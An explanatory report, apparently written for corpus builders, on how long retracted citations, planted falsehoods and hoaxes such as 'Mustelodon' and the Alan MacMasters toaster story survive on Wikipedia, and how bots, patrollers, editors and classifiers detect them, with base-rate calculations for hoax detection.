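A retraction is a journal's formal withdrawal of a paper for error, misconduct or some other fault. Retractions have public dates, so researchers can measure how long Wikipedia takes to react to them. Shi, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia*, matched a database of retracted papers against the English Wikipedia and found 1,181 citations to them on 900 pages.

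In 336 of these cases, the article text mentioned the retraction when the citation first appeared. Editors had added another 608 citations before the retraction, and 237 after it with no warning to the reader. The team excluded 83 that editors had fixed before the retraction and measured how long the remaining 762 went uncorrected. They counted from the date of the retraction or the date an editor added the citation, whichever was later, until an editor removed the citation or put a visible warning in the text. A note in the reference list alone did not count as a correction. This strict rule suits a corpus builder whose cleaning software discards reference lists.

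By 24 October 2024, editors had corrected 484 of the 762. The other 278 were censored observations, and here the researchers could keep them in, using a method called the Kaplan–Meier estimate. It calculates the proportion still uncorrected after t days as

S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × …

with one factor for each day up to t on which a correction happened. In each factor, d is the number of corrections that day, and n is the number of citations that were still uncorrected and under observation just before. A censored citation counts towards n until the day its record ends, and then drops out.

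In a hypothetical study of five citations, editors correct three, after 100, 400 and 900 days. The other two are still uncorrected when the study ends, one after 300 days and one after 1,000.

- At 100 days, one of five goes, so S = 4/5 = 0.80.
- At 300 days, one record ends. S does not change, but only three citations remain under observation.
- At 400 days, one of three goes, so S = 0.80 × 2/3 = 0.53.
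- At 900 days, one of two goes, so S = 0.53 × 1/2 = 0.27.

The median time to correction is 900 days, when the proportion of citations still uncorrected first falls below half. Counting only the three corrected citations would give a median of 400 days. The hoax figures have the same bias, and it can't be removed.

For the real citations, the median was 1,344 days, or 3.68 years, and 67.3 percent were still uncorrected after 1,000 days. The longest case was still uncorrected at 6,107 days, when the study ended. The differences between fields were large.

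| Field of the retracted paper | Citations | Median days to correction |
|---|---|---|
| Physical sciences | 100 | 228 |
| Social sciences | 60 | 724 |
| Health sciences | 324 | 1,846 |
| Life sciences | 278 | 2,720 |

Health, where a false statement can do the most harm, is one of the slow fields. Wikipedia also cites a larger share of retracted health papers (2.2 percent) than of health papers that still stand (0.64 percent). Shi and colleagues suggest that the delay reflects a maintenance backlog, since retractions often come years after the citation, and even a well-organised group of medical editors can't keep rechecking every source it once accepted.

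Retraction Watch's *Some Wikipedia citations to retracted papers persist for years, study finds* (2026) includes a more favourable reading from Laura Kurek, who studies Wikipedia's editors at the University of Michigan. Kurek noted that retracted papers make up less than 0.1 percent of the 1.6 million scientific papers that Wikipedia cites. Haohan Shi replied that the exact figure, 0.034 percent, mostly shows how rare retractions are in science. Kurek's number helps estimate how much of this material a snapshot contains, but Shi is right that it doesn't show how fast editors correct it.

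### What went with faster correction

Shi and colleagues also looked for features of the paper and the page that were associated with faster correction. They report these associations as hazard ratios. A ratio of 2 means that, at any given moment, citations with the feature were being corrected at twice the rate of otherwise similar citations without it. For counts, such as the number of tweets, the ratio compares citations that differ by one standard deviation on a logarithmic scale.

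| Feature | Hazard ratio |
|---|---|
| RetractionBot had flagged the citation | 2.34 |
| The paper was free to read | 1.68 |
| The article described the paper as disputed from the start | 1.63 |
| More tweets about the paper | 1.62 |
| More topic categories on the Wikipedia page | 1.27 |
| More academic citations to the paper | 0.85 |

RetractionBot checks Wikipedia's citations against the retraction database and adds a notice to the reference list. The researchers counted a citation as flagged only from the day the bot reached it. Otherwise the comparison would have been unfair, because the bot can only flag citations that stay uncorrected until it finds them.

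The advantage of a much-tweeted paper faded with time, with the ratio falling from 1.62 to about 1.3 after 1,000 days, as calculated from the published coefficients. Papers cited frequently by other scientists took longer to correct, possibly because editors hesitate to challenge a source that looks authoritative. These are all associations, and free access to a paper, for instance, may go with other things that attract attention.

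The numbers of editors, references and images on the page made no significant difference. This weakens the case for the exposure score in the previous section, which counts recent editors as reviewers. Someone who rewrites one paragraph may never open the sources for the next. Where the edit history allows it, a builder should count only the people who added, removed or questioned a source.

The 1,344 days measure how long bad sourcing lasts, rather than how long false sentences last. Only about half of the citations in the study were to papers retracted for fraud or serious error. The rest were to papers retracted for problems such as plagiarism or authorship disputes, which can leave the findings intact. Even a sentence that cites a fraudulent paper may be true.

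The retracted-citation figures may still be a better guide to subtle falsehoods than the hoax figures are. A retracted citation sits in an otherwise sound article and looks like every other citation, and no patroller reviews it as a new page. But editors had a public list of the bad sources and a program that searches for them, which they rarely have for false statements, so correcting a false statement would presumably take longer.

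### False statements planted as a test

Plain vandalism is removed quickly. In The Signpost (2009), one editor estimated from a random sample that half of all vandalism was gone within about four minutes. Most of it was adolescent fooling around, but roughly 8 percent came from people who seemed to want to leave a lasting, almost invisible mark, for example by changing the spelling of an obscure name.

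Researchers have planted subtler errors themselves to measure how long they last. Route Fifty's *Wikipedia comes clean quick* (2006) describes an early test in which the professor Alexander Halavais added small falsehoods to Wikipedia, such as an Oscar for the film *The Rescuers Down Under*. He expected them to last for some time, but volunteers removed every one within three hours.

In November and December 2007, P. D. Magnus, a philosopher at the University at Albany, added 36 false statements to 35 Wikipedia articles, nearly all of them about individual philosophers. One was that Wittgenstein had paid fines for misusing strychnine on squirrels, and another was that Hume had wrestled with sportsmen in Bristol. Magnus suspected that an editor who found one false statement could find the rest by looking up the same user's other changes, and therefore spread the edits out to leave less of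 a trail. *Early response to false claims in Wikipedia* (Magnus, 2008) describes the experiment, and the raw data are in Magnus, *Fibs in the Wikipedia*.

Within 48 hours, editors had removed 15 of the statements and marked 3 as needing a source. They had left the other 18 untouched, including the one about Hume's wrestling.

*48 Hours on Wikipedia* (Anderson, 2008), a summary for academic publishers, gives a median response time of 2 hours and 15 minutes, but this covers only the false statements that got a response. Including all 36 statements raises the median to 45 hours and 27 minutes. The median time to removal is unknown because editors removed fewer than half of the statements within the two days.

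This result probably overstates how well the process works. By Anderson's account, editors tracing one user's changes fixed 20 to 25 percent of the statements, despite the precautions. One editor removed false claims about Hempel, Montaigne and Aquinas in the order Magnus had entered them. A single false statement from a user who never returns would leave no such trail. Pages on famous philosophers are also well watched, and corrections took about twice as long on the less prominent ones.

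Magnus repeated the test fifteen years later and reported "surprisingly similar results" (*Early response to false claims in Wikipedia, 15 years later*, 2023), although both the site and the people who maintain it had changed. The editor who exposed the Jacob Isaacson article believes that an article like it would not last an hour today. They could both be right, because stricter rules for new pages would stop such an article at patrol, but patrol does not cover a sentence added to an old page.

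The original test covered only the first two days, so it can't show how long the untouched statements would have lasted. If they are like hoax articles, those that survive two days have a good chance of lasting for months.

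## Who finds false content, and what prompts them

How long a false page lasts depends on who looks at it and what makes them suspicious. On Wikipedia, software checks edits within seconds and patrollers check new pages. After that, detection depends on people who happen to watch the page, know its subject or try to use it. Software and patrollers catch most of the false content that is found quickly, but they caught none of the four long-lived hoaxes described below.

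### Filters and bots

An edit filter is a rule that the site's software applies to an edit before saving it. Editors write these rules to block or mark obvious damage, such as replacing an article with obscenities. Bots check edits after they go live and undo the ones that look like vandalism.

Bots look for crude signs of vandalism. According to The Verge's *This machine kills trolls*, Jacobi Carter, then a high-school student, wrote ClueBot in 2007 to score edits by rules about profanity, grammar and personal attacks. Removing a lot of text counted against an edit, and the editor's long record counted in its favour. The bot corrected more than 21,000 cases of vandalism in its first two months. But a grammatical paragraph about an invented mammal would break none of these rules, and a hoaxer with years of edits would score well.

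ClueBot's successor, ClueBot NG, went down four times in the first half of 2011, for days or weeks at a time. Geiger and Halfaker (2013) used the outages as a natural experiment in *When the Levee Breaks*. Reverting bad edits took almost twice as long overall while the bot was down. Editors reverted a smaller proportion of the edits from those periods at first, but they eventually caught up.

A snapshot from one of those periods probably contains more vandalism than usual, and almost twice as much if the average lifetime of a bad edit nearly doubled. The experiment provides little evidence about hoaxes, because Geiger and Halfaker could count only the edits that somebody eventually recognised as bad.

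To reproduce this layer, a builder needs each page's recent edits and some information about who made them. Wikipedia publishes both. On most other websites, which publish neither, a program can score only the wording, and the wording of a careful hoax looks normal.

### Patrollers

Patrollers see a page when it is new and can learn a lot about it. Wikipedia's new pages patrol page describes a toolbar that summarizes the page and its creator, and an optional add-on that detects copied text. Kumar and colleagues note that Wikipedia also encourages patrollers to search the web and verify the references, but a patroller with a long queue can skip these checks.

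In the 2016 hoax data, patrollers flagged 12,901 hoaxes and passed 2,692, a miss rate of 17 percent. (Kumar and colleagues do not explain who flagged the other 5,625 hoaxes in their collection.) The true rate is higher, because undiscovered hoaxes got past patrol too. If there were 1,000 of them, the number supposed in the previous section, the rate would be 22 percent.

A second look soon after patrol seems to help a lot. Patrollers missed 2,692 hoaxes, but only about 1,700 of all the hoaxes in the study lasted more than a day after patrol. Other editors must therefore have flagged roughly 1,000 or more of the missed hoaxes, over a third, within that day. The data do not show what prompted these editors, but the result supports giving new documents to two reviewers instead of one.

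Editors also flagged 960 real articles as hoaxes and later cleared them, about one for every 22 actual hoaxes. The wrongly flagged articles looked even less like normal Wikipedia pages than the successful hoaxes did. Kumar and colleagues take this as a sign that editors rely heavily on formatting.

These figures come from a period when patrollers reviewed 95 percent of new articles within a day. Patrolling has probably slowed since then. On 10 July 2025, a bot report on Wikipedia (2025) listed 13,495 unreviewed articles, a third of them biographies. The English Wikipedia gains very roughly 500 articles a day, so this was about four weeks' worth. If patrollers were still reviewing 95 percent within a day, the other 25 articles a day would each have to wait a year and a half to produce a queue that long.

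A later report, Wikipedia's *User:SDZeroBot/NPP sorting/STEM* (2026), covers only science and technology and listed 603 unreviewed articles on 25 March 2026. One, about a human gene, dated from early December, and another, about an Australian brickworks, from the previous July. Patrollers have complained about their workload for years. The Signpost (2022) reports that one asked the trustees of the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the site, what the foundation was doing to protect patrol from "system overload".

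New editors can also send a draft to a separate queue, Articles for Creation, where an experienced editor reviews it before publication. Samwalton9-WMF (2025) analyzed these reviewers' workload for the Wikimedia Foundation and found that monthly submissions in 2025 were about 23 percent above the earlier average. Part of the increase came from resubmitted drafts, since the number of distinct drafts rose by only 13 percent. Reviews rose by about 25 percent and the acceptance rate barely changed, so the reviewers roughly kept up.

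During a drive to clear the queue in November 2023, the share of drafts that reviewers accepted rose from about 16 percent to 31 percent. Reviewers said this was because people were keener during drives to tackle long, complicated drafts, including good ones that had been waiting for a while. Careless reviewing would also raise the acceptance rate, and we can't tell from the counts which explanation is right. A builder who sets reviewers a deadline should recheck a sample of what they accept just before it.

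### Rules on machine-written pages

Language models make patrollers' work harder because they can produce a plausible article in seconds, while a person still needs some time to check it. Wikipedia's editors responded in August 2025 by changing the deletion rules. Administrators may now delete obviously machine-written, unchecked articles without the usual week of discussion, according to heise online's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist*. Beutler Ink's *Wikipedia Editors Crack Down on AI-Generated Drafts* lists typical signs of such articles, including wrong or nonexistent citations and leftover phrases in which a chatbot addresses its user.

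On 20 March 2026, Wikipedia editors accepted a ban on using language models to generate or rewrite article text, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*. The previous guideline covered only new articles written from scratch. Adair reports that more than 40 editors took part in the discussion (*Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*, 2026). Earlier in March, a suspected AI agent called TomWikiAssist had written several articles and edited others.

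Editors may still use a model to suggest improvements to their own writing or to translate from another language's Wikipedia. They can't punish someone for a suspicious writing style alone. Under the guideline quoted in Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026), they should also look at the person's recent edits and at whether the text follows the content policies.

For a corpus builder, the most useful part of this is the attention to nonexistent citations, since a program can look up titles and identifiers in large numbers. The rest is about who wrote a text, and people wrote all four hoaxes in this section without help from a language model. Under the translation exception, Heise online reports, translators must know the original language well enough to confirm the translation and must check the original article's sources. If they don't check the sources, an accurate translation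 can spread a hoax to another language.

Patrolling other text in the same way would require a queue of new documents, reviewers with time to search for each subject, and a record of every verdict. For Wikipedia, a dataset builder can look up which pages were still unreviewed on the day of the snapshot. But trusted authors can get "autopatrolled" status, which makes the software mark their new pages as reviewed automatically, so a reviewed page has not always had a second reader.

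### People who watch a page

Any editor can put a page on a personal watchlist and see later changes to it. Watchers often know the page well, so they are in a good position to notice a new sentence that doesn't belong. They have less reason to question text that was there before they started watching, and some pages have no watchers.

A false change can also look like routine maintenance. In February 2012, a lecturer at the University of Surrey warned a class not to rely on Wikipedia, and mentioned that a friend had named a false inventor in the article on toasters. After the lecture, a group of students replaced that name with the name of one of the group, Alan MacMasters, who had supposedly invented the toaster in Edinburgh in 1893. The story lasted until July 2022. A watcher comparing the versions before and after the students' edit would have seen one unfamiliar name replace another,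 as happens when somebody corrects a mistake.

Wikipedia does not reveal exact watcher numbers for pages with only a few watchers, because vandals could use them to find unguarded pages. This policy is sensible, but it also hides the numbers from corpus builders for the pages where they need them most. A builder could create a substitute for watchers by assigning subjects to named reviewers and sending them only what has changed since the last snapshot. Reviewers would have far less to read than if they checked whole pages, but they would not catch falsehoods already in the first snapshot.

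### Subject groups

Wikipedia's editors also organise by subject, in groups called WikiProjects. On 7 August 2020, Rextron, a member of the palaeontology group, found an unreferenced article about "Mustelodon", supposedly an extinct mammal. *The longest-running hoax*, by Enwebb, recounts how the group investigated. The article placed the first fossil find at a lake "near the northern border of Panama". There is no such lake, and Panama's northern edge is the Caribbean Sea. The only publication that mentioned the animal was a 2019 book about cats, which had presumably taken it from Wikipedia.

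An editor had already proposed deleting the article in September 2008 because it had no references and the peer-reviewed literature contained no evidence of the genus. Another editor removed the proposal without giving a reason, which is enough to stop this kind of deletion, and the hoax survived for almost twelve more years. Even in 2020, someone challenged the first request to delete it.

The 2008 check worked, but the procedure discarded its result. A builder can guard against this by requiring anyone who overrules a reviewer to cite a source. Old objections are also worth searching for. Wikipedia's edit histories show when someone removed a deletion notice or a hoax warning, so a program could list the pages where one editor raised a doubt and another dismissed it. Most of those pages would be about real subjects, but the list would have included "Mustelodon".

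Doubts recorded in one language edition can also fail to reach the others. The article had copies in Catalan, Spanish, Dutch and Serbian. The Serbian page carried a note saying that all its information came from the English Wikipedia, that the scientific literature had nothing on the genus, and that its validity was questionable. A builder who collects several language editions could find such notes by comparing them.

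### Sweeps of unsourced pages

Finding a hoax does not always take knowledge of the subject. Members of a WikiProject for unreferenced articles look for sources to add to pages that cite none. *Unreferenced articles backlog drive* (SunloungerFrog, 2026) reports that the number of articles tagged "unreferenced" fell from 314,663 in December 2010 to about 39,000 in early 2026, or 0.6 percent of the encyclopedia. More than 150 people joined a drive in March 2026, and a bot searches daily for unsourced articles that nobody has tagged. In April the backlog was shrinking by 153 articles a day, fast enough to clear it in about a year.

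A tag for missing sources is not enough to expose a hoax. The article on "Jar'Edo Wens", an invented Aboriginal god, carried one from August 2009, but nobody flagged the article as a possible hoax until November 2014. An article can also lack sources when its subject is real, as the one on tile-based games did for almost 25 years.

An editor's attempt to find sources exposed Jacob Isaacson in February 2026. The editor searched Google, Google Scholar and the Internet Archive and found only the description of a July 2008 festival event where the filmmaker Scott Johnston and the musician Matt Eaton would perform a piece by Isaacson. The biography cited no reliable sources, but the editor at first thought Isaacson was probably just a very obscure composer.

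The editor then looked at what else the page's creator had worked on and found one other article, about the band Pram, which named Eaton as a member and Johnston as a collaborator. The editor wrote to the band, and within an hour Eaton replied and admitted inventing the composer.

This layer is the easiest to copy because a program can find pages without citations, and the people who then search for sources need patience more than expertise. However, this layer will miss any hoax that has a reference list.

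### Outside readers and journalists

Readers sometimes check a detail because they need to use it. The Chinese novelist Yifan was researching a book when he became interested in a Chinese Wikipedia article about a medieval Russian silver mine at Kashin. The article described the mine's social history, soil and refining methods, but no such mine ever existed at Kashin, which is a real town.

An editor called Zhemao had written the article, along with more than 200 related ones on Russian history, between 2012 and 2022. Zhemao could not read the Russian sources, so she used machine translation and invented whatever was missing. She claimed to have a doctorate from Moscow State University and used at least four other accounts, some of them to support her work. One of her articles reached "featured" status, and versions of it appeared in English, Arabic and Russian. A veteran editor gave her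 an award months before she was exposed.

Yifan noticed that the Russian Wikipedia's articles on the same subjects were much shorter or did not exist. A citation for a medieval mining technique led to an article about modern automated mining. This is a failed verification, where the source exists but does not contain the claim. Russian speakers then told Yifan that other references cited pages or editions that did not exist. After Yifan published the findings in June 2022, volunteers had to review Zhemao's edits to more than 300 articles. Editors had usually checked that an article cited sources and was not plagiarised, but had trusted that obscure foreign books supported the text.

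Real references made the toaster hoax harder to catch in a different way. In 2013 one of the students gave MacMasters a separate page, with a photograph of the student altered to look Victorian. The Scotsman, the Mirror, museums and several books repeated the story, and Wikipedia editors then cited sources like these to support it. A reviewer who opened such a reference would have found the claim there.

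In the end, a teenager in Kent heard about MacMasters from a teacher, looked up the page and thought the photograph looked edited. He said so on Reddit, without suspecting that the article was a hoax. Someone who saw the post shared it on Wikipediocracy, a forum for critics of Wikipedia, whose members uncovered the hoax. Journalists discovered none of these four hoaxes, and they helped spread this one.

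Corpus builders can't plan for a curious novelist to find false content, but they can make it easier for outsiders to report what they find. Yifan reported the problem on a Chinese question-and-answer site and the teenager used Reddit, so in both cases the information reached Wikipedia's editors indirectly. Outsiders would need a searchable corpus, an obvious place to report a document, and someone to respond to reports.

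### Hoaxers who confess

The hoaxers in these cases admitted what they had invented only after somebody else had become suspicious. Eaton did so when asked directly. Zhemao apologised in the same month as Yifan's post. The student behind the MacMasters page gave an interview after its exposure and said that awareness of the hoax had been "widespread". If so, a fair number of people knew the page was false and left it up.

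A late confession can still save work, because it settles whether a subject is real and may reveal other invented pages. Writing to the author of a doubtful page takes almost no effort. However, Eaton's quick reply is only one case, and an author who wants to maintain a hoax can lie, as Zhemao did for years.

### Tracing the sources

In three of the four cases, people exposed the hoax when they tried to trace its sources. They were a group of palaeontology editors, an editor checking a page without reliable sources, and a novelist researching a book. The toaster story is a partial exception, since suspicion began with a photograph. Some hoaxes may also pass this kind of check, and they would be missing from any list of discovered hoaxes. Even so, the cases suggest four things for a reviewer to do with a doubtful page.

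1. **Look for a source older than the claim.** The date to beat is when the name first appeared anywhere on Wikipedia. For MacMasters that was February 2012, a year before he had his own page. This test discounts all the newspapers and books that copied the toaster story, and the 2019 book that mentioned "Mustelodon".
2. **Open the references.** This would have exposed many of Zhemao's articles, but only to a reviewer who could get hold of the books and read Russian.
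3. **Check a concrete detail elsewhere.** For "Mustelodon", a map of Panama was enough.
4. **If the page fails, read the author's other work.** Zhemao's other articles contained more inventions, and the only other article that Isaacson's creator had edited led to Eaton.

The first check is easier for corpus builders because they already hold dated copies of the web. A program could search older Common Crawl releases for the subject of each unsourced page and list the names that don't appear before Wikipedia mentions them. Many of those names will belong to real people and places that only printed books had covered, so a reviewer still has to look for them in a library before discarding the page.

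## Scoring pages for signs of fabrication

Checking a page by looking for an older source or opening its references takes a person at least several minutes. A dataset builder with millions of pages needs a program to score each page for features that hoaxes tend to have and pick out the ones worth checking by hand.

When choosing those features, it is easy to confuse how hoaxes differ from real pages with how the hoaxes that editors catch differ from the ones they miss. Sparse formatting, for example, gets a hoax caught quickly, but many real pages by inexperienced writers are just as sparse. A program that flags whatever editors find suspicious will mostly find hoaxes that editors would have found anyway.

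### Four kinds of clue

Kumar and colleagues started with 301 successful hoaxes, meaning ones that had passed patrol, lasted at least a month and drawn at least five views a day. They matched each with three other articles created on the same day: a hoax that a patroller caught, a real article that an editor wrongly flagged, and a real article that nobody flagged. They then compared the four sets on appearance, links, earlier mentions and the creator's history.

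| Feature | Real, never flagged | Real, wrongly flagged | Successful hoax | Hoax caught at patrol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median length in words | 71 | 81 | 134 | 105 |
| Average share of plain text | 58% | 81% | 71% | 92% |
| Median links to other articles | 12 | 3 | 11 | 0 |
| Median links per 100 words | 7 | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| Another article had already used the name | about 60% | about 60% | 40% | 20% |
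| Creator had registered within the past hour | 3% | 25% | 25% | 60% |

The share of plain text is the number of words left after removing links, images, references and other wiki code, divided by the number before.

Formatting mainly separates the hoaxes that patrollers caught from the ones they missed. The caught hoaxes typically had no links, while the missed ones had about as many as real articles. Sorting pages by formatting alone would make wrongly flagged articles look more suspicious than the missed hoaxes. But both kinds of hoax were longer than real articles, and the missed ones were the longest.

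The link feature is called the clustering coefficient. It is the fraction of pairs, among the articles a page links to, that have a link between them. For example, a page about a village might link to articles on its county, its river, a nearby town and the local railway. Four articles make six pairs, and if five of those pairs have a link, the coefficient is 5/6, or 0.83. An invented village whose page links to a county, a medieval battle, a cheese and an opera singer might have one linked pair, which gives 0.17.

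Real articles tended to have higher coefficients than successful hoaxes with a similar number of links. A hoaxer can add any number of links to a page but can't easily make the articles at the other end link to one another.

Earlier mentions are harder to interpret because the team searched for an article's title anywhere in older text, so a search for *The Times* would also match a Bob Dylan song title. This problem affects every group, though, and the differences in timing were large. Among real articles with an earlier mention, 75 percent had first been mentioned in another article more than a year before they were created, compared with 35 percent of successful hoaxes. For 24 percent of successful hoaxes, the first mention was less than an hour old when the article was created, compared with under 5 percent of real articles. Users without an account had added 45 percent of the first mentions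 of hoaxes and 19 percent of those of real articles. Kumar and colleagues suspect that many of the users who mentioned hoaxes this way were the hoaxers themselves, adding mentions before they created the articles.

Three quarters of the real articles came from accounts more than a year old. But a new account is also a sign of inexperience. A quarter of the wrongly flagged articles came from accounts less than an hour old, the same proportion as for successful hoaxes.

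### Predicting hoaxes and predicting patrollers

The team used these features to train random forests, which combine the votes of many simple decision trees, for four tasks. Each test had equal numbers of positive and negative cases, so random guessing would be right half the time.

| Task | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Tell a successful hoax from a real article | 92% | 98% |
| Tell whether a flagged article is really a hoax | 76% | 86% |
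| Predict whether a hoax will pass patrol | 66% | 71% |
| Predict whether a hoax will outlast a given time | not given | about 75% for a day or more |

AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a program ranks cases. For the hoax task, it is the chance that the program scores a randomly chosen hoax higher than a randomly chosen real article. Random guessing gives an AUC of 50 percent.

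Recognising a hoax was much easier than predicting whether a patroller would recognise it. That makes sense because the outcome of patrol also depends on who is on duty and how long the queue is, and the program had data on neither. The best features for recognising hoaxes were the creator's history and, equally good on its own, the clustering coefficient. The best for predicting patrol were appearance and the creator's history. A builder can therefore copy the hoax detector and ignore the model of what patrollers notice.

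However, the 98 percent figure comes from only 301 hoaxes, all of which had a steady readership and were eventually discovered. Undiscovered hoaxes on unread pages may look different.

The labels may also contain errors. When Kumar and colleagues ran the detector over Wikipedia's full history, it flagged a page that described Maurice Foxell as a children's author and Knight Commander of the Royal Victorian Order. An editor deleted the page, which had lasted 19 months, and the team presents this as a success. But a real Maurice Foxell, a clergyman and author who held that honour, died in 1981. The page may have attached invented details to him, or the program and the editor may both have been wrong. Every "hoax" in the training data is a page that editors flagged and deleted, so the program would also learn to repeat any mistakes of this kind.

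### Readers against the program

Patrollers can search the web to check an article, but most readers don't. To test how well people judge an article from its text alone, the team recruited raters on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. Each rater saw a hoax and a real article side by side and had to pick the hoax without searching or following links. The test used 64 successful hoaxes and 64 real articles in 320 pairs, and ten raters judged each pair.

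The raters were right on 66 percent of the pairs. The program was right on 86 percent of the same pairs when it used all its features, and on 47 percent when it used only appearance features.

That last figure is weak evidence about appearance in general, because the team chose real articles that matched the hoaxes in length, links and formatting, so those features could not help tell them apart. The matching probably also explains most of the gap between the 86 percent here and the AUC of 98 percent, which also measures how often a program ranks a pair correctly. The remaining clues were ones a reader can't see on the page: who created the article, who had mentioned its subject before, and how its links fit together.

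The raters tended to suspect shorter articles with fewer links, although the hoaxes were slightly longer than the genuine articles paired with them. The hoaxes that fooled the most raters were about 2.7 times as long as the ones they spotted easily. Two thirds of the raters believed an article on an invented Malaysian television channel. Slightly more mistook an article on DXMM, a real Philippine radio station, for a hoax. That article was very short and oddly phrased.

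Yet the raters did better than chance, presumably by noticing implausible content, which the program did not use. A system that used both kinds of evidence might do better than the raters or the program alone, but the study did not test one.

### Where later studies disagree

Two later studies used smaller collections of hoaxes, drawn largely from Wikipedia's public list. Elebiary and Ciampaglia (2023), in *The role of online attention in the supply of disinformation in Wikipedia*, collected 190 hoaxes and compared each with all the real articles created the same day. Borkakoty and Espinosa-Anke compared their 311 hoaxes with real articles that had similar titles.

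| Study | Comparison articles | Length of hoaxes | Links per 100 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | One from the same day | Almost twice as long | Fewer |
| Elebiary and Ciampaglia | All from the same day | Similar or slightly shorter, with some very long | Similar |
| Borkakoty and Espinosa-Anke | Similar titles, any date | Shorter: a median of 1,057 words against 1,777 | Not measured |

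The longest comparison articles had probably been on the site for years and had time to grow, so a hoax can easily be long for a new page and short for an old one. The studies also extracted the text differently and chose different hoaxes. Whatever the reason, length is a poor feature to carry over to another collection, because even whether hoaxes are longer or shorter depends on the comparison. Elebiary and Ciampaglia did confirm that hoaxes contain more plain text and fewer links to outside websites.

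They mainly wanted to know whether people invent pages about subjects that are already attracting attention. For each new page, they counted views of the articles it linked to, both in the week before the page was created (B) and in the week after (A), and calculated (B − A)/(B + A). With 120 views before and 80 after, the result is 0.2. A positive result means that the linked articles got more attention before the page was created than after.

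Traffic data existed for 83 hoaxes. In 75 of them the result was higher than the average for real pages created that day, and the mean difference was 0.123. If traffic around the real pages had stayed level, this would mean about 28 percent more views in the week before a hoax than in the week after. (*HOAXPEDIA* reports this finding the wrong way round, with the attention following the hoax.)

The published 95 percent confidence interval, 0.1227 to 0.1234, is far too narrow for 83 hoaxes, eight of which did not fit the pattern. It seems to describe the average of the 10,000 resamples rather than the sample. Correcting for that gives roughly 0.09 to 0.16, which is still clearly above zero.

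A builder could treat new pages on suddenly popular subjects with a little more suspicion. Sudden popularity is a weak clue, though, because public attention also prompts people to write real articles.

Borkakoty and Espinosa-Anke tested whether a program can recognise a hoax from its text alone, which matters most for crawled pages. They trained several small language models on mixtures with 2, 10 or 100 real articles per hoax. They scored the models by F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged pages that are hoaxes) with recall (the share of hoaxes that are flagged) and is low if either is low. The best model scored 0.84 with two real articles per hoax and 0.79 with a hundred, while the weakest model's score fell from 0.67 to 0.11. When the best model was given only the first sentence of each article, it scored 0.62 with a hundred real articles per hoax.

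These results look better than one would expect, given how similar the writing was. The model may have learned incidental differences between ordinary articles and the copies of deleted hoaxes, which the team had to retrieve from the Internet Archive. The team also found that language models predicted the words of hoaxes less well than those of real articles. But the real articles were probably in the models' training data, so this difference could be due to familiarity rather than truth.

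Another of their programs used only the months in which people had edited each page. At the hardest ratio, 97 percent of the pages it flagged were hoaxes, and it found 69 percent of all the hoaxes. However, a hoax's edit history includes the burst of activity when editors discuss deleting it, so the program may have learned to recognise hoaxes that people had already discovered, which would not help find the others.

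### One hoax among a thousand pages

All these tests contain a far higher share of hoaxes than a real corpus does. That share, the base rate, largely determines how likely a flagged page is to be false.

Kumar and colleagues reported 92 percent accuracy in detecting hoaxes, but did not separately give sensitivity (the share of hoaxes caught) and specificity (the share of real pages passed). If both are 92 percent, a detector run on a million pages with one hoax per thousand would flag 920 of the 1,000 hoaxes. It would also flag 8 percent of the 999,000 real pages, or 79,920. Only 920 of the 80,840 flagged pages, or 1.1 percent, would be hoaxes.

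In general, with sensitivity s, specificity c and base rate b, the share of flagged pages that are hoaxes is

sb / (sb + (1 − c)(1 − b))

| Hoaxes in the collection | Hoaxes flagged per million pages | Real pages flagged per million | Share of flags that are hoaxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 460,000 | 40,000 | 92% |
| 1 in 100 | 9,200 | 79,200 | 10.4% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 920 | 79,920 | 1.1% |
| 1 in 35,000 | 26 | 79,998 | 0.03% |

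The last row roughly follows from the earlier estimate of just under 200 hoaxes in a snapshot of about seven million articles. That estimate leaves out hoaxes nobody has found, so the true rate is higher, but one in a thousand may still be too high for Wikipedia. The rate could be much higher on other websites.

If one page in a thousand were a hoax, a builder who deleted every flagged page would lose 87 real pages for each hoax removed, many of them on obscure subjects that the corpus barely covers. Reviewers could use the same score to decide what to read first. They would read 80,840 pages instead of a million and still see 92 percent of the hoaxes.

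Raising the threshold reduces false alarms. For half the flagged pages to be hoaxes, a detector that catches only half of all hoaxes could wrongly flag only about one real page in 2,000. A test with 301 real articles is too small to measure a rate that low. Builders need many thousands of real pages in the test set, even if they have only a few hundred hoaxes.

Adding tests also helps. If each test has 92 percent sensitivity and specificity, each flag multiplies the odds that a page is a hoax by 92/8, or 11.5. Odds of 1 to 999 become about 1 to 87 after one flag, 1 to 7.6 after two, and 1.5 to 1 after three. This calculation holds only if the tests' errors are unrelated. A new account and sparse formatting often go together because beginners produce both, so they shouldn't count as two tests. It is closer to using two separate tests to check whether the page's creator is new and whether its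 references support its claims.

The text model in *HOAXPEDIA* would do better than the table suggests. If its precision and recall were both 0.79 with a hundred real articles per hoax, it wrongly flagged about one real article in 480. At one hoax per thousand pages, about 27 percent of its flags would be correct. That would be accurate enough to guide reviewers, provided the model had really learned to recognise hoaxes.

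### What is left in a web crawl

Most websites don't publish edit histories or authors' registration dates, so the best clues are missing from a crawl. The table lists proposed substitutes, none of which has supporting test results.

| Clue on Wikipedia | Proposed equivalent for web pages | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Creator's age and number of edits | Age of the site, and the number of its pages in earlier crawls | A hoaxer can buy an old site or post on an established platform |
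| Earlier mentions | Date of the first crawl in which a different site names the subject | Crawls miss many small sites and nearly all printed books |
| Clustering coefficient | Link coherence: how many of the linked sites also link to one another | Groups of spam sites link to one another on purpose |
| Length and formatting | None | Every site has its own style |

Builders would have to record the links before extracting the text, because extraction usually removes them. For pages without links, they could try the same calculation with names. If a page mentions four people and places, they could count how many pairs of them also appear together on other sites. People and places with a real connection tend to appear together elsewhere, while an invented biography may link people who had nothing to do with one another.

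The date of a name's first mention looks the most promising of the three signs, because it depends on what other people wrote and a hoaxer can't add a page to an old crawl. But 40 percent of successful Wikipedia hoaxes had an earlier mention of the name, so finding one doesn't show that a page is genuine.

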